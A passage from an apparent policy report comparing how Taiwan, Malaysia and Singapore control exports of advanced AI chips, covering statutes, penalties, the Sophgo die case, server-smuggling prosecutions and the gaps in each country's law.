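| Anywhere else | An administrative fine of NT$3 million, a one-year trading ban or loss of trading registration |

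Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act treats China as a restricted region only for 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment, according to PTS' *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026). Under the Act, a trader can go to prison for sending one of those machines to Shanghai without a licence, but not for sending AI chips there.

The fine is also small. NT$3 million is about $92,500, a third of the price of one H100 server in the American case against Greg Lui. At that price, the imaginary order of a hundred servers would be worth about $28 million. The fine would be 0.3% of that value, while the maximum American civil penalty would be 200% of it. Losing its registration would hurt an established exporter much more than the fine would, but a smuggler could set up another company.

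### The Sophgo order

The most damaging known leak of AI hardware from Taiwan involved bare dies that TSMC made for an apparently ordinary order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die made by TSMC.

TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when American rules forced it to stop. It told the US Commerce Department about the die found in Huawei's processor and suspended shipments to Sophgo, whose order matched that die. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

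It took months for outsiders to grasp the scale. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number at almost three million. The 910B has a TPP of roughly 5,000, so even the lower figure represents as much computing power as

2,000,000 × 5,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 632,000 H100s.

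That is about four and a half times the central estimate of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. Huawei could not use all of it, because it also needed high-bandwidth memory and would have lost some dies in packaging. But its newer Ascend 910C uses two such dies, so two million dies could make up to a million processors, five times the maximum that the head of BIS thought Huawei could make in 2025.

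The US Commerce Department responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List and introduced its presumption about advanced chips made by foundries. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

Taiwan had weaker legal options. To bring a case under the Foreign Trade Act, the government would have had to prove that the dies were strategic high-tech commodities, and even then the Act's only penalty for sending them to China was an administrative fine. The government's clearest response was to add Huawei to its own list of restricted parties in June 2025.

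### What a foundry can see

A control list depends on the seller knowing what the product is, but a foundry makes chips that someone else designed. It receives the customer's description of the chip and a layout file, which records the shapes to print on each layer of the silicon. It can measure the die and count the transistors, and its engineers can often recognise blocks of memory or the circuits that connect a processor to high-bandwidth memory. But the foundry does not need to know what the chip will compute, and customers have good commercial reasons not to tell it.

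Even a correct reading of the layout may not settle whether the chip is on the list. Suppose a die has 100,000 units that each multiply and add 16-bit numbers once per clock cycle. At 1.7 gigahertz, its TPP is

2 × 170 × 16 = 5,440,

which is below the EU's limit of 6,000. At 2 gigahertz the same die reaches 6,400. The customer sets the final speed after the wafers have left the factory, and may also package two dies together as one more powerful chip.

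Sophgo's order would have been especially hard to spot because the company designed its own AI chips, so a large processor did not look out of place. The order's value did not stand out either. Under the American cap of twice the transaction value, a $1 billion penalty implies sales of at least $500 million, compared with TSMC's 2024 revenue of about $90 billion.

Still, TSMC was better placed than most foundries to notice. It had made Huawei's original Ascend 910 until 2020 and could have compared the layouts. Two or three million large dies is also a lot for a fairly small designer, and TSMC could have asked who was buying the finished chips. The American presumption gives foundries a strong reason to ask, because they can no longer rely on the customer's word. Article 13 of Taiwan's Act has no such presumption. It requires a truthful declaration of the end user, and a foundry that believed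 Sophgo would have named Sophgo as the end user.

### Huawei and SMIC on the party list

Taiwan's party list works much like the American Entity List. Officials from several agencies decide whom to add, and an update in September 2025 brought the total to over 10,800 companies and people, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation* (2025). The ministry added another 265 and removed 13 in June 2026, according to 中央社's *戰略性高科技貨品出口管制清單 增265個涉武擴實體* (2026). The additions came from countries including Iran, Russia, China and the United Arab Emirates.

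An update of 601 names published on 10 June 2025 included Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries. The ministry cited national security and arms proliferation. A Taiwanese company now needs a licence to ship controlled items to any of them, according to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025). The exporter has to check the buyer and the declared end user against the list, apply to the International Trade Administration, and wait for an answer before sending the goods through customs.

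The text of the Act already required a licence for controlled items, whoever the buyer was, so listing a buyer mainly changes how officials treat the application. It also affects goods outside the control list, because the buyer's listing is an obvious warning that the catch-all may apply.

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and its foreign direct product rule already bound TSMC before Taiwan listed the two companies. Taiwan's listing adds most where American jurisdiction is weak. If a Taiwanese supplier tried to sell SMIC a controlled chemical or machine part made without American technology, the US government would have no clear basis for stopping the sale, but Taiwanese officials now would. They can also inspect the exporter's records without waiting for a request from Washington.

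The listing does not cover everything a chipmaker needs. In October 2023 Bloomberg reported that Taiwanese companies were helping to build Huawei-linked chip factories in Shenzhen. The Act regulates trade in goods, so it could cover the equipment and materials they supplied, but probably not the construction work. For the same reason, it does not appear to cover a Taiwanese data centre that rents computing power to Huawei.

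The listing also would not have stopped the Sophgo order, because the order did not name Huawei. The Act's prison terms depend on the destination rather than the buyer, so an unlicensed sale of AI chips to Huawei in China still carries only an administrative penalty.

Taiwan does not automatically copy the American list. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports that one Taiwan-based researcher thinks it shouldn't, but wants officials to review the parties Washington listed before 2022. Huawei and SMIC were on the American list for more than four years before Taiwan listed them, so Taiwan's list may have other old gaps.

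### Prosecutions over AI servers

In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged a group of people with allegedly exporting Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to China illegally. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports nine defendants, including a manager at Nvidia and two people from Supermicro, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. Supermicro said the two were former employees and that their arrests resulted from its cooperation with the authorities.

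Prosecutors say 74 servers reached mainland China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. Some defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan, built fake websites and falsified information about the buyers. According to the prosecutors' document, an order for more than eight high-end servers required a visit to the customer. The Japanese route carried eight, the largest number that could be ordered without a visit, though this may be a coincidence.

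The prosecutors sought the maximum five years in prison for four of the defendants, including the Nvidia manager. The Foreign Trade Act also has a five-year maximum, but Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report from that June, said that unauthorised AI chip exports to China were not a crime in Taiwan. The charges therefore probably rest on the Criminal Code, under which ordinary fraud and forging private documents each carry up to five years. If so, the prosecution depends on the lies told to get the servers, and a trader who sent the same servers to China with honest paperwork might have committed no crime in Taiwan.

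In October, prosecutors in New Taipei charged ten people with sending restricted military-grade American chips to China through Hong Kong, according to Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026). The prosecutors faced the same gap in the Foreign Trade Act, because the entry for China on the list of restricted regions doesn't cover any chips.

### Amending the Act or the list

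Politicians had complained about the gap for months. In June 2026 Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the ruling party, said he would propose an amendment. He appeared with the Economic Democracy Union, a civic group that had already held three press conferences on the subject that year (Newtalk, 2026). The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told legislators that his ministry had started work on changing the law but had to consult the agencies responsible for national security, science and finance (TechNews' *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴*, 2026).

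Taiwan also had to meet commitments on export controls it had made in the trade agreement that lowered American tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. Kung said that as a result "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones", according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The government plans to add AI servers and the latest chips to the controlled goods, and The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) says the restrictions under discussion would cover all customers in China. The ministry also wants to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule, according to Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026). It could do this by requiring a Taiwanese licence wherever an American one is already necessary, without claiming authority over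 other countries' products.

At a legislative hearing on 2 November, the main dispute was whether Taiwan needed to change the statute. Some legislators had proposed a new article 13-2, which would name certain chips, wafer materials, components and equipment. Their proposal would also raise the penalties, ban evasion through third countries and require confiscation of illegal profits. According to PTS, Lin Chin-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, argued that the ministry could achieve the article's purpose by announcing a longer list of goods for China.

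Lin's approach is faster and easier to update as chips improve. Article 13 already lets the ministry decide which goods are restricted for which regions, so adding AI chips to China's entry would make unlicensed exports punishable by five years in prison. But a ministry announcement cannot raise the NT$3 million fine, which is far less than the profit on a large order. An announcement would also leave more room for argument over the 50 servers sent through Indonesia, because their first destination was not a restricted region. The best course would be to expand the list immediately and amend the penalties afterwards.

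By early November the ministry was still working out the details. Stricter controls also risk a rebuke from Beijing, as the Taipei Times notes.

### Keeping the newest processes at home

Taiwan also uses laws other than the Foreign Trade Act to restrict where its chipmakers may use their best manufacturing technology. In April 2025 the legislature amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation to let regulators block all or part of a company's foreign investment on grounds that include endangering national security and hindering economic development (Taipei Times, 2025). Officials use this kind of power to keep the technology in overseas factories behind that in Taiwan. They long described the rule as N-1, meaning at least one generation behind, and in late 2025 began to speak of N-2, meaning at least two.

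TSMC started producing 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025. Under N-1 it could make 3-nanometre chips abroad, but under N-2 it could go no further than the 5-nanometre generation, which includes the 4-nanometre chips it already makes in Arizona. This rule limits what TSMC can build in the United States as well as in China, so it protects Taiwan's economic position and its importance to its allies. The US government wants Taiwan to copy American controls on chips for China, but N-2 would slow the move to more advanced production on American soil, which the US government also wants.

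A company can comply with an investment rule and still lose its technology through its employees. In May 2022 the legislature amended the National Security Act to punish economic espionage involving "core" technologies with up to 12 years in prison or a fine of NT$100 million, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026) describes these as technologies whose loss to foreigners would significantly damage national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. The government's list includes chip processes of 14 nanometres and below.

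Prosecutors used this Act in August 2025 against three people accused of taking information about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. One of them had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, and prosecutors said he got former colleagues to supply details that could help his new employer sell etching machines to TSMC. They sought 14 years in prison for him, on several counts, and later charged the subsidiary as well. Tokyo Electron said it had dismissed the employee and found no sign that the company had directed him. The accused faced far longer sentences than anyone in the Keelung case, even though they were allegedly helping a supplier from a friendly country and the servers in the Keelung case went to China.

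## Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act and its 2025 directive on AI chips

Malaysia matters to AI chip controls mainly as a destination for chips. It attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment between 2021 and late 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its Strategic Trade Act 2010 controls goods leaving the country, and Parliament wrote it to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) used the Act to control AI chips, but it is doubtful whether the Act covers all the shipments the ministry wants to control.

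### Strategic items, unlisted items and permits

The Act took effect in January 2011. Malaysia was the second country in South-East Asia to adopt strategic trade controls, after Singapore, according to Conventus Law (2017). MITI's *FAQ* gives the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 as the reason for the Act.

The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), which became the Act, defines strategic items as goods and technology that the minister lists by order in the government gazette. Nobody may export, tranship or bring them in transit without a permit, whatever the buyer wants them for. MITI bases the list on the EU's, as its *Regulatory Updates* (2025) shows.

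Section 12 of the Act is a catch-all for unlisted items, which are items not on the list that could be used in a "restricted activity". A restricted activity is work on weapons of mass destruction or dealings with people who do such work. An exporter must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting an unlisted item if it knows or suspects such a use, or if the authorities have told it of one.

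A civil servant called the Strategic Trade Controller runs the system. The Controller issues permits and guidelines, and decides whether a product falls within a listed class. Only the minister can add a class to the list.

A single-use permit lasts up to six months. Companies with an approved compliance programme can get permits that cover repeated shipments and last up to two years. MITI charges no fee and aims to decide within five working days of receiving a complete application. It can refuse a permit if the country the goods came from regulates their export and has not approved the shipment, so a missing American licence can be enough to block a shipment from Malaysia.

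### End users, brokers and conduct abroad

The minister can also name restricted end users, who may receive goods only under a special permit, and prohibited end users, who may not receive anything the Act covers. These rules apply to unlisted items and do not depend on what the exporter knows. The minister could therefore require a permit for AI chips going to a particular Chinese company by naming it a restricted end user. But according to the FAQ, the list is for parties suspected of involvement in a restricted activity, so the minister would need some evidence of a link to such weapons. Naming a large Chinese company in the gazette would also be awkward for a government that wants good relations with Beijing.

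The original definition of brokering was broad enough to cover freight forwarders, banks and insurers. Since a 2017 amendment, it has covered only people who make or arrange sales from one foreign country to another. They must register if they know or suspect that the goods are for a restricted activity, or if officials have told them so. The duty applies only to listed strategic items, so a trader in Kuala Lumpur who arranges to send loose H100 chips from Taiwan to Shanghai does not have to register as long as the chips are not on the list.

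The Act also bans technical assistance, such as training or consulting, for a restricted activity. If a data centre's engineers helped a customer simulate a nuclear warhead, they would break this ban even if nothing left the country.

The Act applies to people of any nationality, inside or outside Malaysia. It also covers controlled technology sent through equipment in Malaysia. For example, Malaysia could prosecute an engineer in Singapore who emailed a controlled chip design to Shanghai through a server in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres. As with the EU regulation, this rule normally doesn't cover renting out computing power.

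### Searches, interception and penalties

The 2010 text gave Malaysian officers broad powers. They can enter any premises, demand passwords and decryption keys, and recall a ship that has already left port. They can search without a warrant if they might lose evidence while waiting for one. The law treats any goods they find hidden in a ship or lorry as strategic items, so a smuggler could not defend a concealed load of Nvidia H20s by arguing that the chip is below every threshold. The public prosecutor, rather than a judge, can authorise officers to open post and record communications, and can do so orally at first. People under questioning may not refuse to answer on the grounds that the answer would incriminate them.

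The 2017 amendment extended enforcement powers to five more agencies, including the central bank. It also introduced a presumption that goods have been exported once Customs has cleared them for export or they are aboard a ship about to leave. Officers can therefore seize servers on the quay without proving that the servers would have gone abroad.

The original penalties were harsh because they were minimums. Someone who knowingly broke the law by exporting a strategic item without a permit faced at least ten years in prison, a fine of at least RM10 million, or both. Someone who did not know the export was unlawful still faced at least five years in prison or a fine of at least RM5 million. If an illegal arms export resulted in a death, the court could impose the death penalty.

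The amendment kept the figures for prison terms and fines but made them maximums from 8 September 2017. Mohd Yusof (2017), then the Controller, explained in *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall* that the change followed international practice and might attract foreign investment. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* gives the current maximum penalties for section 12 offences involving goods other than arms.

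| State of mind | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Intent or knowledge | 10 years in prison, RM10 million, or both | RM20 million |
| Neither | 5 years in prison, RM5 million, or both | RM10 million |

In the 2010 text, the lower row applies to people who did not know that they were exporting unlawfully but knew or suspected what the goods were for.

RM20 million is roughly $5 million, or about a sixth the value of the imaginary order of a hundred H100 servers. It is far more than Taiwan's fine and far less than the American maximum. Officials can also settle some offences without a trial, for up to half the maximum fine, if the public prosecutor agrees. The amendment created this option, and the regulations described in MITI's *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022) put it into practice five years later.

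### Directive No. 1/2025

The Controller issued Directive No. 1/2025 on 14 July 2025, and it took effect the same day. It applies section 12 to advanced AI chips. MITI had already used the section for ball bearings in December 2024, and used it again for goods usable in nuclear weapons or missiles in August 2025, according to MITI's *Announcements* (2025). Under the directive, an exporter of AI hardware proceeds as follows:

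1. It compares a chip with code 3U090, or a computer with code 4U090.
2. If the product meets the code and the exporter knows or suspects that it is for a restricted activity, the exporter gives the 30 days' notice to the Strategic Trade Secretariat, MITI's export control office.
3. The authorities decide whether to let the shipment go ahead.
4. If they do, the exporter applies for a permit. It must attach a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export control classification.

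Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* notes that 3U090 mirrors the American entry 3A090. 3U090 has the same thresholds for chips but omits the third part of the American entry, which covers high-bandwidth memory. A trader could therefore send that memory through Malaysia to a Chinese chipmaker without giving notice under the directive.

The re-export licence ties Malaysian decisions to American ones. A company that wants to send H100s from Malaysia to Shanghai already needs a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and now it cannot complete its Malaysian application without one. MITI benefits from an American check on the buyer without having to set up its own intelligence service for the chip trade. But a change in US policy can also change what Malaysia allows, without any decision by the Malaysian government.

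Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) points out that the directive is not limited to American chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C also exceeds the limits. The country of origin for those chips would be China, which might not issue re-export licences. MITI avoids this problem by asking for an American licence on its form only "if applicable".

The directive also closes a route through Malaysia's free commercial zones, where traders can hold foreign goods on their way to another country. According to the FAQ, many strategic items can pass through these zones without a permit if they leave within 30 days, but this exemption does not cover unlisted items under section 12.

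### Whether every shipment needs a permit

On the day of the directive, MITI announced a much wider control than the one in the directive's text. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) said that "all exports, tranships and transits" of such chips now required a permit. It also described section 12 as a duty on people who know or suspect that an item is for misuse or a restricted activity. It did not define "US origin", although Nvidia designs the H100 in California and has it made in Taiwan.

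MITI's guideline follows the wider version. It tells exporters to send the Secretariat an assessment form whenever a chip meets the thresholds or they are unsure whether it does, and it does not mention what they know about the chip's use. It describes the directive as covering chips with "potential military or WMD applications", although the Act's definition does not include ordinary military use.

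The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter who neither knows nor suspects a weapons use does not have to give notice. This is the better reading because failing to notify is a crime that can carry ten years in prison, and a ministry should not be able to widen a crime with a press statement. The Controller may issue directives on screening exports, but under the Act the minister decides which goods always need a permit. The wider reading would also be odd if applied to the ball-bearing directive, which uses the same conditions. Few people would suppose that a factory must give 30 days' notice before exporting bearings for washing machines.

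MITI's best reply is that section 12 also applies when officials inform an exporter of a possible weapons use. The Secretariat could find something worrying about the buyer in an assessment form and tell the exporter, who would then clearly have a duty to notify. But this works only for exporters who submit the form, and officials would need a reason to connect that shipment with weapons.

The dispute does not affect every kind of AI hardware. A server with eight H100s is probably already a strategic item, because it is well above the Wassenaar limit on computer performance, which is in the EU list that Malaysia follows. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s is far below that limit. Baker McKenzie advises exporters to check both the Strategic Items List and the directive. The table assumes that the buyer is an ordinary commercial AI company with no apparent link to weapons.

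| Hardware leaving Malaysia | Permit needed on the plain reading? | Permit needed according to MITI's announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | Yes, as a listed computer | Yes |
| Loose H100 chips | No | Yes |
| Server with eight B300s | No | Yes |
| Loose H20 chips | No | No |

Most honest companies will send the form. Doing so takes little effort, and a company that wrongly relied on the plain reading could face prosecution. Smugglers are the ones likely to test that reading in court. A prosecutor could avoid the question by charging a smuggler with giving false information, a separate offence with a much lower penalty. Taiwanese prosecutors seem to have done something similar in the Keelung case.

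### AI training as a "restricted activity"

MITI could also defend the wider control by arguing that training an advanced AI model is itself a restricted activity. The definition is broad, covering any activity that "supports" the development or production of weapons of mass destruction, and BIS justified its own chip controls partly on the grounds that AI models could help with such work.

This reading stretches the wording too far for an ordinary language model. When the chips are exported, the developer is building a general product, and there may be no weapons programme for it to support. The directive also applies only if the exporter knows that the chips are "intended" for a restricted activity, or has reasonable grounds to suspect that they are intended or "likely" to be used for one. The possibility that a user might later misuse a model does not make such use likely. If it did, exporters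 of laboratory equipment and chemistry textbooks would have the same duty.

The second half of the definition is more useful to the authorities because it covers transactions with people engaged in weapons work. Suppose a Chinese company trains chatbots and also runs simulations for a nuclear weapons laboratory. A Malaysian exporter who knows about the weapons work would have to give notice before selling the company any H100s, even if those chips were only for chatbots. An exporter who doesn't know about it and has no reason to suspect it would have no such duty.

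### Adding the chips to the list

The minister could add AI chips to the Strategic Items List without going to Parliament. Every export of them would then need a permit, regardless of what the exporter knew. In July 2025 MITI described its use of section 12 as a way to "close regulatory gaps" while it considered listing them.

By early December 2026, there was no sign that Malaysia had added the chips to its list of strategic items. MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* dates the list's latest amendment to 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive. Malaysia still called the chips "unlisted strategic goods" in a July 2026 notification, WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). It justified the control by citing Resolution 1540 and the exceptions in trade rules for security and for protecting health. That justification suits a control on weapons of mass destruction better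 than a control on all American AI chips.

Because Malaysia follows the EU list, a routine update may add AI chips to its list. If Malaysia copied the EU entry, which has a higher threshold than the directive, and then withdrew the directive, Nvidia's A100 would no longer be controlled. Listing AI chips could also let them pass through the free commercial zones without a permit again, since the exemption there is for strategic items. To prevent this, the minister would have to put AI chips on the separate schedule of items that need a permit even in transit.

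MITI has been reviewing the whole Act since 2023, including how it updates the list. As of November 2025, it planned to introduce an amended Act during 2026 but had not set a date.

### Chips that never leave Malaysia

Even a complete list would not affect chips that stay in Malaysia. The Act does not control imports, and the FAQ states that goods must physically leave the country to count as exports. If the operator in the hypothetical order sold ten servers to a Chinese-owned firm in the next building, it would not need a Malaysian permit. American law treats such a sale as an in-country transfer and may require a licence.

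On 12 November 2026, reporters asked the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American prosecutors have since linked to chip smuggling. Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

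Johari was right that running chips in Malaysia is not an export, even if they are rented to a Chinese customer. But he assumed the most important fact, that all the chips had stayed in the country. Section 51 of the Act lets officials demand information relevant to enforcing it from any company they have reasonable grounds to think holds such information. They could have asked Speedmatrix how many chips it had imported and where each one was.

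A week later the government took a firmer position, although it did not single out Speedmatrix. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that officials would check whether chips brought into or through the country had been re-exported, and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law. MITI is working on the review with the Customs Department.

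The review has to start from poor records. On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysian Customs sees import declarations, but customs codes do not correspond to export control codes, so a declaration may show that a company imported computers without showing which chips were inside. The American government may not have a full list either, because many servers go to Malaysia directly from Taiwan, and until November 2026 most of those sales needed no American licence.

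### A law to monitor data centres

Johari said on 12 November that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips. Companies applying to build a data centre would have to disclose who will operate it, where it will be and how many graphics processors they will bring in.

These figures would make missing chips much easier to find. If an operator declares 800 H100s and an inspector later finds 500, the operator must account for the other 300. The law would need to cover existing data centres as well as new applications, and to require serial numbers and updates when chips move or break. Without serial numbers, an operator could replace missing chips with cheaper ones or with dummies like those in the American case against Yih-Shyan Liaw.

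The disclosures that Johari described do not include customers. An operator could declare 800 H100s, show them all to an inspector and rent them all to a Chinese company. The operator would have hidden nothing from the Malaysian government but would exceed the threshold in the November 2026 US rule on data centres abroad. Malaysia may not want to stop such rentals, since Chinese customers pay for much of its data-centre industry, but it could still require operators to record their large customers. Officials would then have evidence to give BIS when it asks about a particular site, and could help honest operators show that they are not concealing anything.

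In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, US Senator Tom Cotton suggested that the United States help Malaysia screen the true owners of new data-centre companies (Cotton, 2025). He called Malaysia a high-risk transshipment point but credited its officials with starting to crack down. He also proposed faster customs clearance for chips with built-in protection against diversion, which would give buyers a commercial reason to accept tracking.

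### The response to the American licence duty

The American rule, which requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia and four other countries, worried lenders even before its publication. Bankers said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centres were on hold, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 13 November 2026). That figure is an estimate from a week when lenders were nervous, and the paused deals may still go ahead.

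Johari said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply with the rule. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was also asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule treats services to third parties. MITI planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

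Compliance makes sense for Malaysia even though its own law does not require it. Its data centres depend on American chips, and BIS has threatened further restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. But the government is asking companies to follow a foreign rule that it cannot interpret for them and has limited means to enforce.

CNA's *Malaysia PM Anwar chooses ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that on 6 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Johari and the second finance minister to assess the effect of the restrictions on the country's semiconductor industry. Anwar called the matter quite worrying but under control for now, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). Malaysian-owned projects still waiting for chips depend heavily on how quickly BIS decides their suppliers' licence applications.

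## Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act and the Nvidia server cases

Singapore adopted strategic trade controls before any other country in South-East Asia, and its maximum fines for a large shipment are far higher than Malaysia's or Taiwan's. But in the country's main case over AI servers, prosecutors have charged the suspects with fraud instead of illegal exports, alleging that they lied to the companies that sold them the servers.

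### What needs a permit

The Act took effect on 1 January 2003, more than a year before the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. Under the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002), the minister lists strategic goods by an order in the government gazette. The list can include civilian goods that also have a military use or a use in weapons of mass destruction. The minister could therefore list AI chips for their military use, without connecting them to nuclear weapons. Nobody may export or tranship listed goods, or bring them into Singapore in transit, without a permit from the head of Singapore Customs.

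The catch-all for unlisted goods is narrower. It applies when exporters know, have reasonable grounds to suspect, or have been told by an officer that the goods are for a "relevant activity". Relevant activities include developing, producing or storing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that can deliver them, but not ordinary military use.

Singapore's catch-all covers a sale only if the goods themselves will be used, at least in part, for work on weapons of mass destruction, whereas Malaysia's covers any sale to a company known to do such work. Singapore also lets an exporter accused of ignoring grounds for suspicion defend itself by proving that it made all reasonable inquiries and was satisfied with the answers.

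Whether goods passing through Singapore need a permit depends largely on the paperwork. Suppose the imaginary order of a hundred servers changes ships in Singapore on its way from Taiwan to Malaysia. If one bill of lading covers the whole journey and names no recipient in Singapore, this is transhipment. Unless the goods appear in certain schedules or are for a relevant activity, the regulations require a permit only if they stay in the free trade zone for more than 45 days for sea freight or 21 days for air freight. If a Singaporean company instead buys the servers and sends them to Malaysia, it is exporting them and needs a permit if they are on the list.

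The Act also covers brokers who arrange sales between two foreign countries, even if the goods never enter Singapore. They must register before dealing in listed goods that the minister has specified, and need a permit if the catch-all applies. Banks, insurers and shipping companies are exempt if they only provide their usual services.

The Act requires a permit to send controlled technology abroad electronically, or to put it on a computer in Singapore where a person abroad can open it. An engineer who saves a controlled chip design in a shared folder may break the law before any foreign colleague downloads it. But the Act defines technology as information, including software, needed to develop, produce or use goods. Computing time is not such information, so a data centre in Singapore can ordinarily rent H100s to a company in Shanghai without a permit under this Act.

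The table shows the maximum penalties for an unlicensed transfer. Its last row values the hundred servers at $281,000 each, the price in the American case against Greg Lui.

| | First conviction | Later convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, whichever is greater | S$100,000 or 3 times the value of the goods | S$200,000 or 4 times the value |
| Prison | 2 years | 3 years |
| Maximum fine for the hundred servers | US$84.3 million | US$112.4 million |

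Singapore's fine for a first offence can exceed the maximum American civil penalty of twice the transaction's value, but its prison terms are much shorter than those in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan or Malaysia.

### AI chips on Singapore's list

Singapore's control list probably does not cover AI chips at the American thresholds. *Updates to Singapore’s Strategic Trade Controls* (2024) says the 2024 list combined the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2023 munitions list with an EU list from the same year. Singapore published a new list on 1 October 2025, which took effect that December, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Strategic Goods Control Legislation Amended to Update Control List* (2025). The EU's first threshold based on total processing performance (TPP) took effect only in November 2025. If Singapore again used the previous year's EU list, its new list has no such threshold.

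In that case, an H100 on its own is not a strategic good in Singapore, but a server with eight of them probably is, because it exceeds the older Wassenaar limit on computer performance. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s does not exceed that limit. A later list based on the EU's 2025 version would cover both the H100 and the B300, but not the A100.

Singapore does not enforce American export controls to fill this gap. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' statement of 12 November 2026, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the government said that it "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", but that it expects companies to take such controls into account and does not condone evading them through fraud or dishonesty. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, took the same position a few days later,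 after the United States announced a licence requirement for AI chips going to Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

This policy suits a country that trades heavily with both the United States and China. If Singapore had enforced every American control, it would have had to block Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allow it again a few months later, without making either decision itself. But the policy also means that a company can send an unlisted chip to China against American law without breaking Singaporean law, provided it is honest about doing so. Honesty is difficult in practice because American law gives suppliers a strong reason to ask who the end user is. The buyer must then either tell the truth and probably be refused the chips, or lie and risk prosecution for fraud.

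### Sales billed in Singapore

In January 2025 American lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter urging strict licensing for countries that failed to stop shipments to China. Nvidia reported that customers billed in Singapore provided about 18% of its revenue, or roughly $23.5 billion, in the financial year that ended that month. But in February a Singaporean minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

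The gap arises because an invoice and a shipment can go to different countries. Suppose an American cloud company has a purchasing office in Singapore, which orders $28 million in Nvidia hardware for a data centre in Japan. Nvidia sends the invoice to Singapore and has the hardware shipped from Taiwan to Japan. If Nvidia sorts its revenue by billing address, it records a $28 million sale in Singapore, although nothing arrived there.

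The 18% is therefore a poor measure of how many chips passed through Singapore. But the figure of less than 1% does not rule out smuggling, since 1% of Nvidia's revenue that year was about $1.3 billion. The smaller figure may also leave out servers that Singaporean companies bought from other manufacturers, as in the fraud case, because Nvidia would have sold the chips inside to those manufacturers.

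### The fraud case

Police and customs officers raided 22 places on 26 February 2025 and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The officers were acting on an anonymous tip. Prosecutors charged three men the next day.

The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. Officials thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips and might have gone on to another country, but they were not certain of either.

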